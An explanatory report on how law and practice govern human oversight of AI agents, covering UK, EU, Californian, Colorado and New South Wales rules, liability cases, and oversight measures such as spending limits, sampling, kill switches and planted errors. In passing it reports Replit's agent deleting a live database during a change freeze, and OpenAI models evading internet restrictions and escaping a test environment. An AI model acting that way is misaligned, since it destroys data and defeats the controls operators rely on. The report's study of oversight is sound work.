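UK law now also allows the retailer to admit that the rejections are automated and provide the safeguards. If 20 of the 290 asked for a human review and each review took 20 minutes, the recruiter would need less than seven hours, and she would spend that time on people who think something went wrong. The weakness is that a qualified person whom the agent ranked 140th gets the same email as everyone else. Most rejected applicants don't know why they failed and have no particular reason to ask for a review.

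Many employers may be making automated decisions without recognising it. The ICO talked to more than 30 employers for a March 2026 report on recruitment, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The report found that many employers were likely to be relying on solely automated decisions, as quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The sample is too small to estimate a national rate, but the finding suggests that the label "human in the loop" is a poor guide to an employer's legal position. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

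### What the ICO expects of companies that use agents

The ICO says that an agent is not a legal entity, and that an organisation using one remains responsible for what the agent does with people's information. It is harder to determine which organisation is responsible. Data protection law puts most duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use the data. Legal 500 reports that some developers describe themselves as controllers only for building, maintaining and securing an agent, and leave everything else to other companies. The ICO wants the term read broadly, so that a company that sets an agent's permissions and access may become a controller. Under that reading, the hiring agent's vendor could be a controller as well as the retailer.

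The ICO also suggests that deployers register each agent to an owner and set its purpose and permissions. This would partly close the gap that allowed the clerks' private refund agent, but only if the retailer found the agent.

None of this is binding yet. The call for evidence sets out the ICO's current reading of the law (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). Guidance will follow in spring 2027, according to the ICO's *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026). The ICO must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account. The code is not expected to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The underlying Act is already in force, though, so an employer can't wait for the code before telling rejected applicants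 about an automated decision.

### The EU's AI Act

How data protection law applies to a decision depends heavily on whether a person was involved. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, assumes that a person is involved and sets conditions for that involvement. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that employers use to filter applications or evaluate candidates. A tool that only books interviews might not count as high-risk because it performs a narrow procedural task, but the retailer's agent would, because it also profiles people.

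Article 14 is mainly a duty on the provider, the company that builds the system. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
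- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or bring it safely to a halt, with a stop button or something similar.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of the deployer, here the retailer. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, and report serious incidents. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months, so a firm that deletes a private agent's records after 30 days would be in breach if that agent screened applicants. They must also tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

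Before using a high-risk system at work, employers must also inform workers' representatives and the workers who will be "subject to" the system, such as those it assesses for promotion. This duty would not require the retailer to tell its finance staff that an agent issues the refunds they reconcile, because refunding customers isn't a high-risk use and the staff aren't subject to the agent.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force on 27 July, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The new date for employment systems is 2 December 2027, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. Until then, the AI Act does not prevent the retailer from assigning oversight of the hiring agent to an untrained temp, though the GDPR still applies.

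The Commission began enforcing the transparency rules in Article 50 on 2 August 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*. One rule requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. A candidate who receives the agent's questions about Sunday shifts should therefore be able to tell that they came from an AI.

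### California and Colorado

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions, and the two most detailed state schemes differ over whether having a human reviewer changes what the law requires.

California's privacy agency issued rules on automated decision-making technology that took effect in January 2026. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must notify people before using it, explain on request how it reached a result, and let them opt out, with some exceptions. A business can offer an appeal to a human instead of an opt-out, and an employer can refuse an opt-out request for some hiring tools if the tools work as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate.

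The rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft would also have covered technology that substantially helped a person decide, but the agency dropped that wording after businesses objected. The rules therefore don't cover a hiring agent if a recruiter meets these three conditions for every application.

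Since October 2025, separate regulations from California's Civil Rights Council have applied the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems, whether or not a person makes the final choice. They also require employers to keep the systems' data for four years.

Colorado takes a broader approach to influence. In 2024 it became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law, but it repealed that law before it took effect. The replacement, signed on 14 May 2026, applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. According to Mondaq's *Colorado's Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026), for the law to apply, the output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must influence the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The hiring agent does all three. The law would still apply even if the recruiter spent the whole 25 hours reading applications, as long as the ranking influenced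 her choices.

Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) describes what the retailer would owe applicants in Colorado. The retailer must notify applicants before using the agent and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, explain the decision and the agent's part in it in plain language. The applicant can then ask the retailer to correct inaccurate data and to have a trained person reconsider the decision. That person must have the authority to override the agent and must not defer to its output. But this review is required only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer with thousands of applicants will probably argue that reviewing their rejections is not. The new law also dropped the annual impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care that its predecessor would have imposed.

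It is unclear when Colorado will be able to enforce the law. The state adopted final rules in late November, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). The AI developer xAI had already sued over the earlier law, and it has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the new one. The attorney general has agreed not to pursue violations that occur before the court rules on that request or within 14 days afterwards. Applicants can still sue for discrimination under other laws.

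Whether genuine human review takes the hiring agent outside the rules therefore varies a great deal.

| Law | If the recruiter genuinely reviews every application | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The rule on solely automated decisions no longer applies | In force |
| UK rules on automated decisions | The special safeguards no longer apply | In force since February 2026 |
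| California's privacy rules | The rules on automated decisions no longer apply | Existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's law | It still applies if the ranking influenced the outcome | Applies from 1 January 2027, with state enforcement on hold |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | They still apply | Apply to hiring from 2 December 2027 |

The laws in the first three rows give employers a reason to add a reviewer and to exaggerate what the reviewer does. Colorado's test avoids this, but it also covers many decisions that a person really made.

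### Agents that allocate work

New South Wales has addressed the subject through workplace safety law, passing the Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act in early 2026. A digital work system can be an algorithm, AI, automation, an online platform or other software, whether or not it counts as an agent. A business that uses such a system to allocate work must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that doing so does not put workers' health and safety at risk. The business must consider whether the system creates excessive workloads, unreasonable performance measures or surveillance, or discriminatory practices.

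Hiring mostly falls outside this duty. But if the retailer let an agent assign warehouse orders, and the agent kept giving the heaviest ones to whoever had worked fastest the day before, the retailer could be in breach as soon as people were at risk of injury. The duty would apply even if a supervisor approved every shift. Union officials with the right to enter workplaces also gain the power to have a relevant system opened for inspection when they suspect a breach, which could help uncover patterns that no single worker can see. The Act doesn't give an individual worker the right to have a person reconsider a decision, which Article 22 gives a rejected applicant.

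### Who is liable when the agent gets it wrong?

Two North American cases test whether a company can pass responsibility to its software, and whether a software vendor can pass it to its customers. Neither involved an AI agent that plans and acts by itself, but both are likely to influence arguments about agents.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a customer whose grandmother had died asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him he could book at the full price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline refused his claim because, under the policy on another page of the site, it did not give such refunds after travel. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

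A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in February 2024. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that the customer had no reason to check one page of the site against another. He received about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to dispute, and the ICO's view that agents are not legal entities supports the same conclusion. If the hiring agent told a candidate that the job paid £34,000 when it paid £28,000, and she resigned from her old job as a result, the retailer would be unwise to blame the agent.

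*Mobley v Workday* is a discrimination suit against a vendor of hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and that all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, and it replied that its customers make the hiring decisions.

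In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the claim to go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' "agent", in the older legal sense of someone to whom an employer delegates part of its own job. Mobley had alleged that the software took part in deciding whom to reject, rather than just applying employers' criteria. The judge reasoned that discrimination law would lose much of its force if employers could escape it by delegating such choices to software instead of people. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. These preliminary rulings determined whether the case could continue and in what form, and did not establish that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

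If the theory succeeds, it will matter even more for AI agents, because a vendor whose product searches, ranks, writes and books does much more of the employer's job than one whose product sorts a spreadsheet. The theory would also weaken contract terms that make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term may settle which company ultimately pays, but a rejected applicant never signed it and could still sue both. Colorado law goes further. Courts there divide fault for discrimination between developer and deployer according to each one's share, and contract terms that protect a company from the cost of its own discriminatory use are void.

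### Do oversight rules protect people or the systems?

Almost all these laws rely on a person who can recognise a bad output and change it. Ben Green, who studies government technology, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that this reliance is misplaced. He reviewed 41 policies from around the world that called for human oversight, compared them with research on how people use algorithms, and found that people mostly could not do what the policies expected. They deferred to bad advice, and when they overrode the algorithm they often made the result worse.

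Green's main objection is that requiring human oversight makes a faulty or controversial system look acceptable, so an agency can adopt one that it could not otherwise defend. When the system harms somebody, attention falls on the front-line employee who failed to catch the error rather than on the people who bought or built the system. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, but Green thinks the law helps create the problem.

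He was writing about government algorithms, before companies had agents based on language models. The later experiments on supervising agents support the first half of his argument, because people missed many silent errors and were often confident anyway. Article 14 of the AI Act also illustrates his point, since it relies on overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, and there is little reason to think awareness corrects it.

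The best reply is that oversight duties are useful even if the overseer catches few errors. Article 26 makes the retailer, not the recruiter, responsible for ensuring that the overseer has enough training and authority. If the retailer gives the recruiter two seconds per application, the retailer is in breach. The UK safeguards let a rejected applicant complain and require a person to consider the complaint. Without such duties, the retailer could tell the applicant that the computer had decided and do nothing more. SCHUFA also shows that courts can treat a decision as automated even when a human passes on the machine's result.

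This reply is convincing for people who know that something has gone wrong. It is much less convincing for the applicant ranked 140th, who has a right to contest the decision but no way of knowing that the agent misread her CV. Colorado's 30-day explanation would help her more than a right she has to think of using. If the agent ranks women slightly lower than men throughout, individual explanations are unlikely to reveal the bias, because each ranking can look reasonable by itself.

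Green proposes instead to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would be able to examine and reject its case. That would suit a benefits office better than a retailer, because the public doesn't vote on how a retailer hires, but both could be required to produce the evidence. None of the oversight duties described here requires a deployer to measure how many bad decisions its reviewers catch.

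## Which oversight arrangements work, and what do they cost?

Researchers have tested few oversight arrangements, so the case for most of them rests on incidents, arithmetic and professional advice. Limits on what an agent can do have the best support, because they don't depend on a person noticing a mistake. Checking a random sample takes little effort and can reveal common faults. Asking people to approve a long series of actions has worked poorly in experiments.

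### Singapore's framework

The fullest official advice is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, the Singapore government's agency for technology and media. It is for organisations that build or buy agents. Following it is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. IMDA revised the framework in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies.

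The advice is that an organisation should assess an agent's risks and limit its powers before deploying it, decide who answers for it and which actions need a person's approval, test and monitor it, and give its users the information and training they need. Risk depends on how bad a mistake would be and how likely one is. Mistakes are worse if the agent can change records as well as read them, or if nobody can undo its actions. They are more likely if the task is complex, or if the agent chooses its own steps or reads untrusted material such as web pages. The refund agent would be fairly risky despite the small sums, because it sends money that the retailer can't easily get back.

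IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee everything agents do at scale, so organisations have to choose where to focus their staff's attention. It illustrates these choices with companies' accounts of their own agents. The accounts show what companies do, but they are weak evidence that the arrangements work because they rarely include error rates.

### A named owner for every agent

IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, issued by a central system and tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The records should show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. The retailer's inventory entry for the refund agent would list its purpose, permissions and vendor, the head of customer service as its owner, and the people who can stop it.

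An entry like this would have helped the analyst who discovered that the agent had overpaid on every bundle since March, then could not get any department to fix the problem. The IT department could also use it to see whom to warn before a change. IMDA advises organisations to review an agent again when its model or tools change or its performance drops, with a lighter review for small edits to its instructions. PwC Singapore, which uses agents to draft reports, makes one person accountable for the tool's use and oversight, while the team that built it watches for model changes.

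No study has compared how quickly organisations correct errors with and without an inventory. Security teams keep finding agents they had missed, which suggests many inventories are incomplete. Maintaining an inventory takes fairly little time. If the retailer has 25 agents and spends an hour on each every quarter, that comes to 100 hours a year. Searching for unrecorded agents will probably take longer.

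### Permissions and spending limits

A retailer can instruct its agent never to refund more than the customer paid, or it can program the payment tool to reject any larger refund. IMDA prefers the second approach, especially for riskier actions, because an agent may ignore or misread an instruction, as Replit's agent did when it deleted a live database during a freeze on changes.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director chooses which employees' records the agent may use and caps its transfers at the total of base salaries plus a margin. Hardware outside the agent's control blocks anything beyond these limits. Similarly, if the retailer normally refunds £30,000 a day, it could stop all payments once the day's refunds reach £45,000.

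These limits reduce the damage from an error but do little to prevent one. A £60 refund for the £35 kettle would pass both of the retailer's limits, because the customer had paid £60 for the bundle and one refund adds little to the daily total.

Limits can also contain agents that nobody knows about. By default, the drug company MSD restricts any agent in software it buys to the vendor's own product. Under such a rule, an agent that the retailer didn't know was in its help-desk program could still draft replies, but it could not reach the payment system.

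Limits are easier to test than human attention because a tester can try to break them. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested a property company's agent by logging in to seven accounts and asking indirectly for information that each user was not allowed to see. The retailer could ask a test copy of its agent for a £10,000 refund.

The main drawback of limiting an agent is that it prevents some useful work. One agent refused a claim for a broken lamp because the IT department had not given it the gift-card records. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, initially barred its coding agents from connecting to outside tools. It later began allowing approved connections, and dropped some of its original setup requirements because they were complicated and discouraged developers.

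### Approval for a few actions

Human approval can stop a mistake before it does harm, but too many requests cause approval fatigue. IMDA therefore advises requiring approval only for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and at other points that users choose.

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software, applies this idea to its own IT requests. It scored each type of request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether the company could undo the mistake, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An AI agent resolves 60% of requests, such as password resets, with the employee who made them, and a reviewer audits a selection biweekly. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

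Replacing its old ticketing software saved Dayos $121,000 a year in licence fees, but IMDA gives no figures for the agent's errors or the engineers' time. Dayos also classifies requests for access as fully reversible, which is questionable. If the agent wrongly lets an employee open the salary files, the employee will still know the salaries after the access is withdrawn.

Elestio, whose agents sometimes published work without a clear human reviewer, requires a named person to approve actions above a threshold. Naming the approver prevents people from assuming someone else will check, but it doesn't ensure the approver has the time or knowledge to check well.

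Suppose the retailer requires approval for refunds above £200, and 40 of the day's 1,000 requests qualify. At three minutes each, the approvals take two hours, whereas approving all 1,000 would take 50. The retailer could use some of the time saved to give each large refund 12 minutes, which would take eight hours in total. The approver would still never see a wrongful refusal or a mispriced kettle, so the retailer might also require approval for unusual cases, such as refunds on bundles.

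How approval is requested also matters. IMDA recommends keeping requests short and stating the risk, and suggests that approvers give written reasons for high-risk decisions. Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their own answer before seeing the agent's. For example, a clerk would work out that the kettle's share is £35 before seeing the agent's figure of £60, which should make her less likely to anchor on it. They draw on earlier research into AI-assisted decisions but have not tested the method with agents. Some evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI, and reviewers would also have to redo much of the agent's work.

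If no approver is available, IMDA advises blocking the action. At the retailer, this should mean leaving the case open, because refusing the customer is also a decision.

### Reviewing a sample

By checking random samples, reviewers can find errors that approval rules miss, including wrongful refusals. If a fraction *e* of decisions are wrong and a reviewer draws *n* at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is about 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If 2% of the refund agent's decisions are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

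The reviewer also has to recognise the error. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that she recognises 40% of the errors she sees, which is close to the share of silent errors that programmers fixed in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

| Decisions reviewed | Staff time at three minutes each | Chance the sample contains an error | Chance the reviewer finds an error |
|---|---|---|---|
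| 50 | 2.5 hours | 64% | 33% |
| 150 | 7.5 hours | 95% | 70% |
| 375 | about 19 hours | over 99% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 50 hours | 100% | over 99% |

A clerk might recognise more errors in refunds than programmers did in code, or fewer if she has only three minutes, but nobody has measured this. The figures in the last column also depend on her misses being unrelated to each other. If she has learned the same outdated bundle policy that the agent uses, she will approve every mispriced bundle, however many she reviews.

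Reviewing a sample corrects few individual mistakes. A sample of 150 contains on average three of the day's 20 errors, so the other 17 customers still get the wrong result. The sample is more useful for finding the cause. Once the reviewer notices one mispriced bundle, the retailer can search for the others.

A small daily sample can be worthwhile if a fault persists. Over five days, daily samples of 50 have a 99% chance of including at least one error, and the reviewer has about an 87% chance of recognising one. Rare faults are much harder to find. If one decision a day is wrong, a daily sample of 150 has a 15% chance of including it.

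Targeted samples can find errors with less checking. Suppose all 20 errors are among the day's 100 refusals. A random sample of 15 refusals has a better than 95% chance of containing an error, and checking them takes 45 minutes, compared with 7.5 hours for 150 cases. The retailer would still need a sample of all decisions, because it doesn't know in advance where the errors are.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

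Organisations can start with close review and relax it as evidence builds. Since October 2026, Utah has allowed an app from Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The app can choose from only eight creams, gels and similar products.

HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes a pilot in which a physician must check an AI app's prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients. The app then prescribes directly to another 400, and a physician reviews those decisions every week. After that, a physician checks at least 10% once a month, though Becker's Hospital Review reported in October that this last check would be weekly.

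When review relaxes depends on the app's performance as well as on patient numbers. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that physicians must agree with at least 95% of the app's prescriptions before the pilot can move to the next phase. The app must also have caught every "hard stop", meaning a patient who does not qualify for the drug and whom it should refer to a physician immediately. If the pilot misses a benchmark, it does not advance, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

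These are sensible tests, but 100 patients are too few to show that serious mistakes are rare. If physicians agreed with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the long-run agreement rate could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. If ten of those patients should have triggered a hard stop and the app caught all ten, it might still miss about a quarter of such patients in the long run. Physicians who see the app's choice before making their own may also be more likely to agree with it.

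Utah has already tightened one such test, in an earlier pilot where the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. Doctronic could originally move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of medicines now needs its own 250. Under the old rule, a company could qualify mostly on one common type of drug and then apply lighter review to drugs that physicians had hardly checked. The retailer could set separate tests for bundles and gift cards for the same reason.

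After about three months, physicians or other licensed practitioners still had to authorise every Doctronic request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. Utah's pilots show that a regulator can tie lighter oversight to results, but it's too early to tell whether lighter oversight is safe.

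Review takes the most physician time at the start. Holland & Knight report that two physicians review each of Nolla's first prescriptions. At five minutes per review, 100 patients would require about 17 hours of physician time, and each patient pays around $5 a month for the app. When physicians check only one prescription in ten, reviews per prescription fall by up to 95%, so a company has a strong incentive to reach that phase.

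### Readable logs

Clearer logs save reviewers some time, but they barely improved accuracy in the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

Logs are easier to justify as a tool for investigation. If each refund takes 20 steps, the agent produces 20,000 log entries a day. Reading them all at five seconds each would take almost 28 hours, but once someone finds a mispriced bundle, a search can find every other refund that used the same policy. IMDA recommends making logs impossible to delete and setting automatic alerts for events such as repeated failed tool calls. These alerts would catch some visible faults, but not a plausible refund of the wrong amount.

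Good records of policies can also prevent mistakes. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, found that its agent gave inaccurate answers to security questionnaires when it relied on expired documents. The company recorded how documents related to each other and when they expired, so that the agent would use only current ones, rather than instructing the agent to be more careful. The retailer could do the same with its bundle policy, but it would have to keep the dates accurate.

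### A tested way to stop the agent

In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI got around restrictions on its internet access and reached an outside chatbot. A monitoring system detected this and a person acknowledged the alert. The run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff were unsure whether it needed to stop, and it continued until someone shut it down manually about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

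OpenAI has since introduced a system called Control Room. Every research job gets an identification number, which the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before producing any output. When someone cancels a job, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds, even if the job's own code fails to stop. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) adds that if Control Room itself fails, all research jobs lose access to the models.

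This is a strong design, but the 35 seconds start only after someone or something has decided to stop the job. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, OpenAI has not published independent test results or figures on how often it uses the system and the number of false alarms.

The refund agent handles about 100 requests an hour, so it would handle about one more in 35 seconds and 250 in two and a half hours. The retailer would gain more from deciding in advance who may stop the agent, and for what reasons, than from a slightly faster switch. More than half of respondents to ISACA's poll did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system.

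The retailer could find out by running a drill in which a clerk reports a fake fault and the IT department measures the time from the report to the last payment. The drill would also show whether stopping the agent stops payments it has already ordered. At OpenAI, other parts of a cancelled job can keep running after the model stops producing output.

Actually stopping an AI agent always sends its work back to people. If a clerk needs 12 minutes to settle a refund by hand, 1,000 requests from a single day would take 200 hours of staff time, and customers would probably have to wait.

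OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes using several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can limit the harm. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI concluded from this that it should not rely on isolation alone. It acknowledges that its new safety requirements slow its model releases.

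### Notice to staff and a way to report errors

The employee at Outbuild didn't know the agent existed, so they could not check the meeting it had booked. IMDA advises organisations to tell users what an agent can do and whom to contact if it malfunctions, and to tell people at the start of a conversation that they are dealing with an agent.

Its advice mainly covers people who talk to an agent or use one in their own work. The warehouse worker who saw the cracked kettles does neither, but may be the only person who could notice that the agent is wrongly refusing refunds. So the retailer should also tell staff whose work the agent affects.

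Utah's rules for the pharmacists who receive AI prescriptions offer a good model. Nolla's prescriptions are labeled as AI-initiated and include the overseeing prescriber's number. Companies in the prescribing pilots must give pharmacists a direct line to a licensed professional. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by referring fewer cases to people. By contrast, a retailer that judged its AI agent only by the share of cases the agent settled without human help would give managers a reason to refer fewer cases.

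There are no published figures from the pilots on how many errors pharmacists have caught, and no study has tested whether informing staff makes them report more of an agent's errors. A label takes very little work once someone has added it to the software, but handling reports takes more. If staff send 12 reports a day and each takes ten minutes to investigate, that adds two hours of work a day, some of it on refunds that were correct.

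### Keeping reviewers alert

Reviewers rarely find out what they have missed, so an organisation can plant errors and count how many they catch. Mitchell and colleagues call these "canaries". The retailer could add 20 wrong refunds to its reviewers' queues each month and block the payments. If the reviewers catch eight, they are probably missing many real errors too. With only 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could be between about 19% and 64%, so the retailer should combine the results of several months.

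The planted errors need to resemble real ones, because an obvious error, such as a £6,000 refund for a kettle, would only test whether the reviewer is paying any attention. Reviewing 20 cases a month takes an hour at three minutes each, and inventing plausible ones probably takes longer.

The dangerous command that Anthropic's testers saw was a planted error, so planting errors clearly works for measuring attention. It is less certain whether it also keeps people attentive. Programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did better after seeing their first results, but no study has followed reviewers for months.

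IMDA suggests warning signs that are cheaper to track, such as very short review times or a low rate of rejections. Mitchell and colleagues caution that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may try to improve the measure rather than serve its purpose. If the retailer rewarded clerks for rejecting refunds, they might reject correct ones.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. They based these proposals on older research and did not test them on people who supervise agents. Settling five refunds a day by hand would take a reviewer an hour, but she would keep learning what ordinary prices look like. She could also help take over if the agent had to stop, an ability that IMDA warns organisations may lose.

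Training should probably describe specific mistakes. Most programmers who missed silent errors had done some extra checking but did not know what to look for. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, trains recruiters to expect its agents to misinterpret unusual career paths, which gives them much more to check than a general warning about automation bias would.

Training won't help much if reviewers have a reason to approve everything. Mitchell and colleagues advise against choosing reviewers who benefit when an agent's work passes, and against setting targets that discourage scrutiny. At the retailer, a target of 20 cases an hour would discourage scrutiny.

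### Does oversight cancel the savings?

Research partly supports the objection that people who must check everything an agent does might as well do the work themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that checking can take longer than doing the task, and they cite a study in which users of one agent spent more time inspecting its output than on any other kind of interaction. Programmers who caught a silent error spent almost 11 minutes on one short function.

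Checking does not always improve the result either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

How well oversight of the refund agent works, and what it costs, depends on how many cases people check and how thoroughly. The following figures are hypothetical and assume that a full recheck takes as long as settling the refund by hand.

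| Arrangement | Staff hours a day | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks settle all 1,000 requests | 200 | None |
| A three-minute check of every decision | 50 | 150 |
| A full recheck of every decision | 200 | None |
| A full recheck of 40 large refunds, 50 random decisions and 15 refusals, plus four hours for reports and maintenance | 25 | 175 |

The objection therefore holds for full rechecks of every decision, but selective checking keeps most of the savings. The quick check of every decision might still correct more mistakes. If it catches 40% of the day's 20 errors, eight more customers get the right result, whereas selective checks would cover only about 10% of decisions.

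If staff cost £20 an hour, the quick check costs £1,000 a day, or £125 for each of the eight errors it corrects. That makes little sense for a £25 overpayment, but it would be worth spending on a benefit claimant who might otherwise lose a month's income. The retailer will also tend to undervalue checking, because the customer bears most of the loss when the agent refuses a valid claim.

The time savings can be much larger when the original work is slow. At a financial institution in Hong Kong, Cyber Sierra's agent cut the time to complete a security questionnaire from over 100 hours to 15 minutes. The 15 minutes apparently excludes any time staff spent checking the answers. But if a person spent three minutes checking each of 300 answers, the checks would take 15 hours, and the institution would still save about 85% of the time.

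An agent can save less time in hiring. If a recruiter has to read all 300 applications, the agent may save time on searching and scheduling, but very little on choosing whom to interview.
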